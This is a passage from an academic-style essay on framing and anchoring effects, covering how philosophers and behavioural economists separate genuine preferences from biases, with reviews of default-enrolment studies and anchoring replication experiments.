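The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that the way someone describes an option can rationally affect a choice. He accepts that many well-known framing effects are errors. For example, people rate minced meat more highly when the label gives the percentage that is lean instead of the percentage that is fat. They usually haven't noticed that the two labels are equivalent, and people in such experiments tend to back down when someone points this out. Bermúdez is interested in people who know that two descriptions fit the same act and still respond to them differently.

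One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his fleet, and he prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. He knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks that preferences like these can be rational in a complicated situation, because each description of the act brings out different reasons.

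Critics doubt that the example supports his conclusion. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, suggest that he confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon faces a terrible trade-off between obedience, which he values, and the killing, which horrifies him. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) proposes that preferences like Agamemnon's hold only if other things are equal. It adds that if frames are among the things people choose between, framing effects can be rational without violating the standard principle that redescribing an option should not change its value. That leaves open which differences between options may matter, a question the philosopher John Broome also raised.

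The relevance assumption excludes a frame that affects people without their knowledge but not a frame they weigh, and Bermúdez draws nearly the same line. But a frame can also keep people from thinking about something they care about. Bermúdez discusses Macbeth, who sees murdering King Duncan both as bravely taking the throne and as betraying his guest. While Macbeth thinks only of bravery, his duty to his guest may drop off his list, as the sales tax does in the supermarket. An observer who read the list then would wrongly exclude the duty from Macbeth's values.

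A frame can also help people who never weigh it. In a 1975 experiment by Mischel and Baker, children could have a small treat at once or a bigger one if they waited. Those told to think of the treats in unappetising terms, such as marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds", waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think about how good the treats would taste waited 5. Presumably no child considered the resemblance to clouds a reason to wait. The relevance assumption correctly excludes the resemblance from the children's values, but calling its influence a bias is misleading, because it helped them get the treat they preferred. A machine that removed every influence the assumption excludes would have made them worse at waiting.

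### What the agent would weigh if informed

One way to repair the assumption is to exclude a factor only if the agent would leave it off the list even after learning about it and paying attention to it. The diner would list the poison as soon as someone mentioned it. Shoppers count the tax when they can see it. When Chetty and colleagues tested their tags on students, the share who worked out a bill to within 25 cents rose from 18 to 75 per cent. The chocolate buyer who learned about the salt would probably recognise it as what they had liked. An ordinary buyer who learned about the wheel would not treat its number as a reason to offer more, so the wheel stays excluded.

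The repair even helps with factors that matter only as evidence of something else, such as the date on a chocolate wrapper. A shopper who knew exactly how fresh the bar was would leave the date off the list.

Chetty and colleagues use a similar idea to calculate what the tax costs shoppers. They assume that people choose what is best for them when they can see the full price, and they use those choices to judge the ones made when the tax is hidden. They acknowledge that this gives the wrong answer if people also make mistakes when they can see the full price.

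Drawing attention to a factor can also make it seem more important than it was. American food rules tolerate small numbers of insect fragments in chocolate. Many buyers who heard this while holding a bar would put it back, although the fragments are harmless and they have enjoyed the same chocolate for years. The repaired assumption would no longer exclude the fragments from these buyers' values. Perhaps they cared about insects all along, or perhaps the news made them squeamish and they would eat the chocolate again next week. The answer may depend on how vividly someone describes the fragments and how long the buyers have to get used to the idea.

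The repair doesn't help with sunk costs, because the concertgoer knows all the facts and is thinking about the £60. To exclude the £60, we would have to ask what she would weigh if she were informed, attentive and free of errors in reasoning. Philosophers have defended theories of this kind for decades as accounts of what is good for a person.

### Full-information theories

According to Railton, what is good for a person is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors in reasoning. He gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids. Railton calls such desires objective interests because natural facts determine them, whatever the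 person thinks (Zhuang, 2025, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*).

The phrase "want themselves to want" is important because a fully informed traveller does not need a map but would want their uninformed self to carry one. The repaired assumption covers only what the informed agent would weigh, so it could miss advice that is useful because the actual agent lacks information.

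Lonnie's story also supports the earlier point about unnoticed tastes. In a passage quoted by the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016), he tries a lime-flavoured soda, or the mineral water he used to scorn, and feels better. After several trips, he starts to want clear drinks whenever he feels bad, and to dislike milk. This can happen even if he never learns about dehydration. Under the relevance assumption, his new habit might count as a bias, but a fully informed Lonnie would approve of it.

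Loeb (1995) describes a related test proposed by Richard Brandt, in which a desire is rational only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly as much criticism and correction by facts and logic as possible. This is a more thorough version of showing the concertgoer the subtraction. If she still wanted to use her ticket after going through the argument as often as she liked, Brandt's test would give us no reason to call that desire irrational.

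Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. To judge which life would be best for someone, their informed self would have to know what it is like to live each possible life. But some lives can't be experienced as they are normally lived by someone who knows about the others. A person who grew up in a closed religious community may be content there because they have never imagined living differently, and an informed self who remembered many other lives could not experience that contentment. The informed self could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but it might then have conflicting reactions and no way to decide between them. Sobel also worried that the informed self might see the person's ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would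 be better off dead.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the way information affects people depends on their character. An adviser who could take in everything about every possible life might therefore need a different character from the person they advise. It is then unclear why that person should accept the adviser's wishes as a guide to their own good.

These objections are most serious when the question is how someone should live. The repaired assumption usually requires much less than full information, perhaps only one more fact about a bar of chocolate or a supermarket bill. A shopper who has read a price tag is still recognisably the same person. But Rosati's objection can apply to small amounts of information too. If a graphic description of insects in chocolate changes what a buyer cares about, we learn little from their informed choice about what they cared about before.

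The repair also loses much of what made the original assumption attractive, because an observer can no longer tell preferences from biases by looking at the list of things the agent actually weighs. The observer needs a list of what the agent would weigh, which the agent has never made and the present decision channel doesn't contain. Two buyers could have identical lists today and respond differently to the same news about their chocolate. An experiment can sometimes show what people would weigh, as the tags did in the supermarket, but nobody can run a similar test on a decision about whether to have children.

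The observer must also decide which information matters and what counts as an error in reasoning. This is easy in the poison example. But if the observer calls it an error for the concertgoer to weigh the £60, they have assumed that she doesn't care about wasting it, and whether she cares is what they were trying to find out.

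## How do economists decide which influences on choice to ignore?

Economists who assess policies face much the same problem as the observer of the concertgoer. For well over half a century they have relied on revealed preference, which treats whatever a person chooses as the best option available to them. This method fails when rearranging a menu changes what a person chooses from it. In behavioural welfare economics, economists try to judge what is good for people who choose like this. To do so, they need their own relevance assumptions about which features of a situation don't count, and they usually make them without examining what goes on in the chooser's mind.

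### Choice with frames

In the standard theory, a choice problem is a set of options, *A*, and a choice function picks one of them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame, *f*. A frame is information the chooser can observe that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples are the order of names on a ballot, the option an online shop has preselected, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. An extended choice function *c*(*A*, *f*) gives the person's choice for every combination of options and frame.

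In this notation, the chocolate buyer's options are to offer £1 or £3, the frame is the number on the wheel, and the choice changes with the frame. An economist could just as easily call the nuts a frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn about this with the example of a matchmaker who has to find a man for a particular woman. One could write the men as the options and the woman as the frame, but pairing the same man with a different woman is a different outcome, and the economist has to know that before writing down the model.

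An observer who ignores the frame can learn almost nothing about some people's preferences from their choices. One of Salant and Rubinstein's imaginary people gives each option a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that option, and takes the option with the highest result. Any option can win with enough advertising, so the observer eventually sees this person choose every option. Another person takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. Knowing the mood would help only if the observer also assumed that choices made in a good mood reflect the person's preferences. Otherwise the person could just as well have the opposite preferences and follow them only in a bad mood, which is the problem of the negated reward again.

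A third example shows how attention can be mistaken for preference. A shopper notices the jams on a shelf in a fixed order, considers only the first few, and buys the one they like best among those. An observer who doesn't know how many jams the shopper considers can conclude that one jam always beats another only if the shopper both notices it sooner and likes it more. The resulting ranking treats noticing and liking identically. An observer who does know the number can separate the two. If the shopper considers only one of two jams, the purchase shows which they notice first, and if they consider both, it shows which they prefer. But this works because the model already specifies how the shopper chooses.

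### Unambiguous choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use the term "ancillary condition", which is nearly the same as a frame, for a feature of the choice environment that may affect behaviour but that a planner treats as irrelevant when evaluating the result. Their examples are the time of the choice, the presentation of the options, the salience of a default and exposure to an anchor. They don't include hunger, because it changes what a meal is worth to the person eating it.

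An economist could avoid the distinction by treating every feature of the situation as part of the options. The buyer would then choose between "a bar bought after the wheel stopped at £100" and keeping the money. But each option would exist in only one situation, so the economist could learn nothing from that choice about any other.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining a planner who has to choose on a person's behalf. A red car is still red when the planner chooses it, so the planner can usefully ask which colour the person would pick. But a condition of the choice itself, such as when the person decides, changes when somebody else takes over the decision. Such conditions are ancillary, meaning that they can be ignored in judging what the person values. When an arbitrary number influences a choice, Bernheim and Rangel think common sense is enough to classify it.

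The test gives an odd result for Sen's dinner guest, who won't take the last apple. Her politeness concerns what she does, so she might be delighted if her host put the apple on her plate. The test therefore counts her politeness as a condition of choice. That is reasonable if the host wants to know whether to give her the apple, but not if an observer wants to know whether she cares about manners.

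Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places, and their main proposal works wherever it is drawn. Option *x* is strictly unambiguously chosen over option *y*, written *x*P\**y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any situation the analyst counts as relevant to welfare and under any ancillary condition.

We may be able to conclude little from the rule. Suppose a shop sells the chocolate bar at a fixed price, and the buyer will pay up to £1 after the wheel stops at £0.01 and up to £3 after it stops at £100.

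| Price of the bar | After £0.01 | After £100 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.80 | Buys | Buys | Buying is better |
| £2 | Walks away | Buys | None |
| £4 | Walks away | Walks away | Walking away is better |

At £2 the rule permits both actions. The relevance assumption left the same gap because it did not determine which offer the wheel had distorted. Adding evidence can widen the gap. If the buyer is willing to pay £5 after a wheel stops at £1,000, the rule no longer settles the choice at £4 either.

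The same thing happens with anchors that vary continuously. Bernheim and Rangel describe a consumer who maximises *u*(*y*) + *dv*(*z*), where *z* is spending on one good, *y* is spending on everything else, and the anchor sets the weight *d*. Suppose *u* and *v* are square-root functions, the consumer has £10, and *d* runs from 1 to 2. The consumer spends £5 on the good at the lowest anchor and £8 at the highest, so every amount from £5 to £8 counts as optimal under the rule. The rule excludes £4 and £9, because the consumer would prefer £5 to £4, and £8 to £9, whatever the anchor. If anchors had little effect, the range would be narrow and the rule would give nearly the same answer as standard economics.

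Under the rule, an option can count as best on a given menu even if the person never chooses it from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Both taking nothing and taking strawberry could count as best, since the person takes nothing when offered the full range but prefers strawberry to every alternative when the decision is less overwhelming.

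Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation never ranks options in a circle, and that no other relation can distinguish between more options without sometimes overruling a choice. The analyst can reach more verdicts only by pruning, which means declaring some situations irrelevant to welfare, perhaps because they confuse or manipulate people. To advise the buyer at £2, the analyst would have to discard the choice made after one of the wheel spins, and the choices themselves don't indicate which one.

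### Betting on coin flips

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2007) doubt that choices alone could ever be enough to reveal well-being, even for a perfectly rational person. They describe someone who always chooses cake over a painful death. Her well-being might depend on which options she has as well as on what she gets, and she might be happiest if somebody imposed death on her without an alternative. Asking her to choose between having the option of cake and not having it wouldn't help, because being offered that choice would already give her the option. We all reject this story because of common sense, not because of anything she does.

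Other cases are harder to dismiss. Someone who shares whenever they can may enjoy giving, or may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody ever asked. Their behaviour would be the same either way. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that any behaviour, combined with any claim about which circumstances are good for people, is consistent with full rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a closely similar theorem ten years later, but they could fit any reward function by varying the planner, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin keep the planner rational and let the person's well-being depend on the menu of available options.

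They nevertheless think that choices can reveal mistakes if the economist first assumes that certain things don't matter to people. Their example is a woman who bets on a fair coin. If she has just seen three heads, she takes a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, and turns down one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, she accepts a lower average payout in order to win more on heads. If she has seen no flips, she takes whichever bet pays more on average.

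If the coin is fair, the bet she turns down after three heads is better, because both bets have an even chance of paying $120 and the one she rejects pays $5 more the rest of the time. If she cares only about average winnings, her choice makes sense only if she thinks the chance of tails is more than about 54 per cent. She seems to believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

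This inference assumes that her preference for money does not depend on coin flips. She may simply like winning on tails after a run of heads, just as the chocolate buyer may like naming prices near recent numbers, and in that case she has made no mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin do not claim that her bets rule this out. They reject it because the fallacy is a simpler explanation and also accounts for what she does elsewhere.

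Once economists accept that a person commits the gambler's fallacy, they can use it to find out what she likes. Suppose that after a coin lands heads three times, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She thinks tails is more likely, so she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of getting oranges. She must like oranges more than apples. An economist who thought she just enjoyed betting on a change could not draw this conclusion. Kőszegi and Rabin write that her preferences are "revealed by behavior, even though they are not implemented by behavior".

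*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) sets out a general procedure for telling mistakes from preferences. The economist makes the minimal assumptions about preferences needed to infer a person's beliefs from their bets, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the economist looks for a theory of the error that explains behaviour in as many other settings as possible. The procedure also covers people's beliefs about themselves. For example, someone who is hungry may bet that they will order a full meal next week, and someone who has just eaten may bet on an appetiser, even though the order will depend on how hungry they are then.

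Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment that found an error like this among heroin addicts. Researchers asked long-term addicts what they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those who were craving offered significantly more than those who were not, although the dose was for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin infer that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they aren't currently feeling. That is plausible, but the price difference alone shows only that at least one group misjudged the dose's value, and the craving addicts may have overestimated it.

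The chocolate buyer's case is harder than any of these because there is no correct price to compare with the £3, whereas a coin has a true probability and an addict eventually finds out how strong the craving is.

### Choosing the same way in both frames

An economist applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs to know what a person would choose in every frame, but most data show each person's choice in only one. Goldin and Reck developed a method for this situation in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020). They illustrate it with an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. 40 per cent of customers permit this when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent permit it when they have to opt out to refuse.

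The method rests on four assumptions:

- Frame separability: the option a customer really prefers doesn't depend on which option is the default.
- Frame exogeneity: whether a customer faces the opt-in or the opt-out version is unrelated to what they would choose in either, as when the company assigns versions at random.
- The consistency principle: customers who would choose the same option in both versions prefer that option.
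- Frame monotonicity: the default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The 40 per cent who give permission under opt-in chose against the default. By monotonicity, they would also give permission under opt-out, so they are consistent. Under opt-out, 35 per cent refuse, and they would also refuse under opt-in. The opt-in and opt-out groups contain different customers, but exogeneity means both percentages apply to the whole population. So 75 per cent of customers are consistent, and 40 out of those 75, or about 53 per cent, prefer to share their data. In general, if *Y*₀ is the share choosing an option when it is not the default and *Y*₁ is the share choosing it when it is, the share of consistent people who prefer it is *Y*₀/(*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁).

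Frame separability requires that a person's preferred option stay the same when only the frame changes. It is the relevance assumption applied to the default instead of the wheel. The consistency principle serves the same purpose as the competence assumption, which ruled out a buyer who hates nuts.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to pensions at a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm stopped asking new employees to sign up for its pension plan and began enrolling them unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under the old policy and 85.9 per cent under the new one. Adding the 49.1 per cent who signed up under the old policy to the 14.1 per cent who opted out under the new one gives 63.2 per cent who are consistent. Of these, 77.7 per cent prefer to be in the plan.

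The other 36.8 per cent follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they want. Goldin and Reck show how estimates of their preferences depend on which further assumptions one is willing to make.

| Additional assumption | Employees who follow the default and prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Following the default is unrelated to preferences | 77.7% | 77.7% |
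| It is unrelated among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Employees resist the default only when enough is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The assumption that following the default is unrelated to preferences looks wrong for this firm, because the groups with more consistent employees also contained more who wanted the pension. The other two assumptions are both believable, but they give estimates about 15 percentage points apart for the share of default-followers who want to be enrolled. Under either one, most employees overall prefer enrolment, so an employer would not need to choose between them to reach that conclusion.

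Researchers could learn more by changing how carefully people choose. Suppose the internet company made its privacy settings easier to use, and the proportion of customers who choose consistently rose from 75 to 95 per cent, while the proportion who consistently share rose from 40 to 45 per cent. Then a quarter of the newly consistent customers (5 of the 20 percentage points) would prefer sharing. This inference requires another relevance assumption, that easier settings don't change what customers want.

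Each of the four original assumptions can fail. Without monotonicity, economists can infer from the pension data only that at least 35 per cent of employees want to enrol. A majority may even prefer an option that most people reject in both frames. For example, if 30 per cent choose it in one frame and a different 40 per cent choose it in the other, all 70 per cent are choosing inconsistently, and all of them might prefer it.

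Separability would fail if employees took the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck doubt that they did. The new policy enrolled people at a contribution rate of 3 per cent of salary. If employees had seen that rate as a recommendation, those whom the firm had not enrolled automatically should have moved their own contributions towards it, but they did not.

The consistency principle fails, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge, when people make the same mistake in both frames, because the method treats the mistake as a preference. Some employees may stay out of the plan under either policy only because they give too much weight to spending now, and the method would count them as not wanting a pension. A similar error could occur with the chocolate buyer if the observer had seen only wheels that stopped at £80 and £100. The buyer might pay £3 after both, and the observer would mistake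 the £3 for an undistorted price.

### Misunderstood options

An economist who wants to discard some of a person's choices needs a reason that doesn't presuppose what the person prefers. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, proposes that a choice is mistaken when the person misunderstood the options. The economist can then set that choice aside and rely on choices the person made while understanding the options correctly.

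This works for the supermarket shoppers who overlooked the sales tax, because they misjudged what they would pay, and for the woman who bets on tails after a run of heads. It works less well for the concertgoer, who may know that her £60 is gone and still attend.

Anchoring is a difficult case for the test. The chocolate buyer knows what the bar is, what it contains and how much money they are offering. To show that the buyer misunderstands how much they will enjoy it, an observer would first have to know their true enjoyment. If understanding covers only facts about the bar and the money, the buyer has understood everything, and the test gives no reason to discard either offer.

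Economists can also let people say which of their choices are mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid laboratory subjects to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke the rules they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit.

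That is better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion, because the subjects set the standard themselves. But consistency alone doesn't determine what they should choose. A chocolate buyer who agreed that the wheel should make no difference could be consistent by offering £1 every time or £3 every time.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to reconstruct what a person would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has stable preferences that don't depend on context, and the shell interferes with what the agent is trying to do. Purifying someone's preferences then means working out what the inner agent wants.

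They object that perfect reasoning need not remove the effects of context. A diner might take cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, a diner who knows the calories and knows that the cafeteria arranged the counter may still feel more like cake when the cake is in front. The diner has overlooked no fact and made no error of logic, so there is no mistake for better reasoning to correct. An economist who calls the effect a mistake has assumed that the position of the food can't matter to what the diner wants.

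Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, disputed the critics' claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis, that economists have little evidence about them, and that policy should help people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He also distinguished his own view of welfare from that of the behavioural economists they criticised. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues accepted that Hausman did not fully endorse behavioural welfare economics, but maintained that his response also implicitly relied on an inner rational agent.

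Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that economists can explain purification in structural terms without supposing that anyone has a rational agent inside them, although he thinks this explanation faces two serious challenges.

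Beck seems right that purification doesn't require an inner agent. An engineer can say how much weight a rusty bridge would bear if it had no rust, without assuming there is a sound bridge inside it. But the engineer knows what the bridge would be like without rust, while consistency alone doesn't determine what a diner would prefer without bias. Preferring cake and preferring fruit would both be consistent, so Infante and colleagues can still ask what makes one of these preferences the diner's own.

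Bernheim and Rangel's rule largely avoids the criticism because it involves no claim about hidden preferences, and it would not rank cake against fruit. The criticism applies more directly to Armstrong, whose planner and reward function resemble the shell and the agent. However, the relevance assumption doesn't require preferences to be free of context. If the diner thinks "that cake is right in front of me, and I enjoy taking what's nearest", the cake's position is something they weigh and may be something they value. The disagreement is about a diner who wants the cake more because of its position but never considers that position. Under Armstrong's rule the influence is a bias, while Infante and colleagues would say that nobody has identified an error.

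### Frames and the decision channel

Economists mostly decide what counts as a frame case by case. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, reports that this kind of analysis has spread well beyond behavioural economists in some fields. But each field has its own behavioural concerns, which adds to a sense that every solution must be specific to its context. The decision channel would provide a general criterion, because the agent's own modeller would determine which factors to exclude.

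The two approaches lead to different answers about Armstrong's pair of agents. An economist would see identical offers and call the wheel a frame for both agents, even the one whose modeller lists it.

The economist does better with the unnoticed salt and the overlooked sales tax. The salt is a property of the bar. Everyone knows shoppers care about how much money they have left, so the economist treats the tax as part of the price and its visibility as the frame.

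That advantage comes from knowing what people generally care about, and it shrinks when people differ. An economist who calls a seller's rudeness a frame does so for every customer, whereas under the decision channel it would not count as a frame for customers who lowered their offers on purpose because of it.

An economist who could observe the channel might use it to check a frame rather than replace it. Goldin and Reck inferred from contribution rates that employees did not treat the pension default as advice, but that evidence is about the workforce as a whole. If some employees' modellers listed the default as a recommendation, frame separability would be doubtful for those employees, and the economist could exclude them when estimating the preferences of the rest.

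## Can the decision channel be found in a human mind?

An economist could check whether a frame passes through the decision channel only if people have such a channel and an outsider can tell what passes through it. Armstrong stipulated that his chocolate buyer has a separate modeller and assessor. Whether real buyers have anything similar is a question for psychology, and the experiment behind his example is less reliable than its fame suggests.

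### Anchored prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), describe an experiment with 55 MIT business students. The students saw six products, including wine, luxury chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They had a reason to answer honestly, because some of them would really buy something. If a student's second answer counted, a random draw set the price, and the student bought the product only if that price was no higher than their stated maximum.

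Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. The 20 per cent of students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the 20 per cent with the lowest. Yet over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lesser one.

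Ariely and colleagues infer that people usually come to a purchase with a range of acceptable prices in mind. Suppose a student would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine, and her digits are 25. She can't decide from that range alone whether to buy at $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. If someone then asks about the better wine, she already knows it must be worth more than $25 to her. Her later answers are consistent because she remembers the first one, which could easily have been no.

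The number influences her in a more complicated way here than in Armstrong's film scene. The digits may have changed her first answer without her weighing them. But she does weigh that answer when she prices the second bottle, so any effect the digits had reaches the second price through the decision channel. The relevance assumption excludes the digits from her values but not the first answer they helped to set. An observer who saw only her later choices would find them consistent and have little reason to look for an anchor.

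Ignorance of the product can't explain the whole effect. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people, mostly MIT students, listen to a piercing 30-second tone. They asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest nothing. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group wanted 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group 40 and the group asked nothing 44, although they all knew how unpleasant the tone was.

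The group with no anchor also had numbers in mind, because they had studied a screen showing that the computer would draw prices between 5 cents and $1. They may therefore not provide the neutral baseline that an observer of the chocolate buyer lacks.

### Replications with random numbers

Other researchers have mostly found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment at UCLA with random numbers that students generated on a computer. In one version, 79 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each of six products. The number had a statistically significant effect for only one product, a financial calculator, though for all six, students with numbers in the top fifth asked at least slightly more on average than students with numbers in the bottom fifth. In another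 version, 78 students named the most they would pay, and the number had no significant effect on any product. Fudenberg and colleagues also found no anchoring when people priced simple lotteries. They had moved the product experiment from a classroom to a laboratory and replaced some of the products, so perhaps the original effect was real but depended on details of the setting.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds. People who had considered a high payment asked for about 29 per cent more than people who had considered a low one, compared with 50 per cent more in the original experiment. They also explained why surprising first results often shrink. Suppose that one in ten of the effects researchers look for is real, that experiments detect real effects 80 per cent of the time, and that 5 per cent of tests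 for unreal effects come out positive. Out of 1,000 effects, 80 real ones and 45 unreal ones would then test positive, so a single positive result would be right only 64 per cent of the time.

In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) gave each of 316 people in Amsterdam a bottle of wine and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They used dice so that nobody could take the price for a hint about what the wine was worth. Each person said whether they would sell the bottle for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. The half with the higher rolls wanted €6.07 on average and the half with the lower rolls wanted €5.79, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers calculated that an experiment of this size had a 99 per cent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for.

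| Experiment | Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | Milk chocolates | $5.62 | $7.36 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | Cordless keyboard | $38.85 | $47.28 |
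| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | Milk chocolates | $4.82 | $4.19 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | Cordless keyboard | $30.70 | $28.31 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, selling | Wine | €6.29 | €6.74 |

Ioannidis and colleagues also compared earlier experiments in which people priced goods for real stakes, sorting them by whether subjects could have believed that the number gave information about the good's price. Only their own experiment and those of Fudenberg and colleagues used numbers that subjects clearly knew to be random, and together these show an effect very close to zero. The other experiments show a sizeable effect, which is larger for things people rarely price, such as unpleasant sounds, than for things like wine and books.

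The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger than the evidence for the anchoring of prices. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results covering all kinds of numerical judgement. On average, high and low anchors moved people's answers apart by 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect by the standards of psychology, and it stayed large after they allowed for extensive publication bias. But they found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number and when people had something to gain from answering well. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, also found that less informative anchors have less effect, but that incentives make little difference.

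Two other studies make it harder to conclude that random numbers never affect prices. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), pooled earlier data with new replications and found that anchoring's effect on what people will pay is generally robust. Ioannidis and colleagues object that the instructions in these replications didn't explain where the numbers came from, so subjects may have thought they were related to the real price. The objection is fair, but *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) tested it in an online experiment by telling some people more about how the anchor had arisen, and this strengthened the effect instead of weakening it as the objection would predict.

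All this suggests that a number people could mistake for a hint often changes the price they put on an everyday product by 10 to 30 per cent, while a number they know to be random changes it by a few per cent or not at all. Armstrong's invented buyer, who triples their offer because of a wheel in a film, is much more suggestible than most people.

How anchoring works matters for the relevance assumption, though the effect doesn't need to be strong. If numbers mainly affect people who take them for hints, then many anchored buyers resemble the traveller who knowingly uses a spinning wheel as a guide to local prices. Their modellers pass the number on as evidence, and their error is a false belief about what it indicates. Ioannidis and colleagues mention an older experiment in which about a third of the subjects said they had thought their own social security number was informative. If they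 did, the number influenced them through the decision channel, even though anchoring is the standard example of a bias.

In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that scores of how easily anchors sway a particular person have very low reliability. An observer therefore can't correct a buyer's offers for anchoring just by testing the buyer once and subtracting the result.

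### Asking people what they weighed

The simplest way to find out what a person's modeller passed on is to ask them, as the older experiment did. But people's answers may be inaccurate, which was already a problem for learning what they value. Accurate answers are harder to give here because people have to describe how a decision came about.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot identify what influenced their choices. They asked 52 shoppers in a store to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explain the choice. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each one rose from left to right, from 12 to 17, 31 and 40 per cent. The shoppers gave reasons such as the knit or the sheerness, and none mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of them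 denied it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

The shoppers may have described the decision channel correctly, even though the stockings look like a clear case of an influence that bypasses it. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), suggest that shoppers examined the stockings in order and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the best so far. Position would then determine the order of the comparisons, but shoppers would still be comparing quality. A shopper who said "I went by the knit" would be telling the truth about what they weighed. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller had pointed out in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson asked for something their subjects couldn't have observed. Seeing the effect of position requires comparing many shoppers,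 and each shopper had seen only their own choice.

If Newell and Shanks are right, the relevance assumption leads to the same conclusion, and the reports support it. Position affected the choice, but the shoppers didn't list it, so it isn't one of their values. Their denials are a problem for someone who asks people to name every cause of their behaviour, but Armstrong's observer only needs people to name what they took into account.

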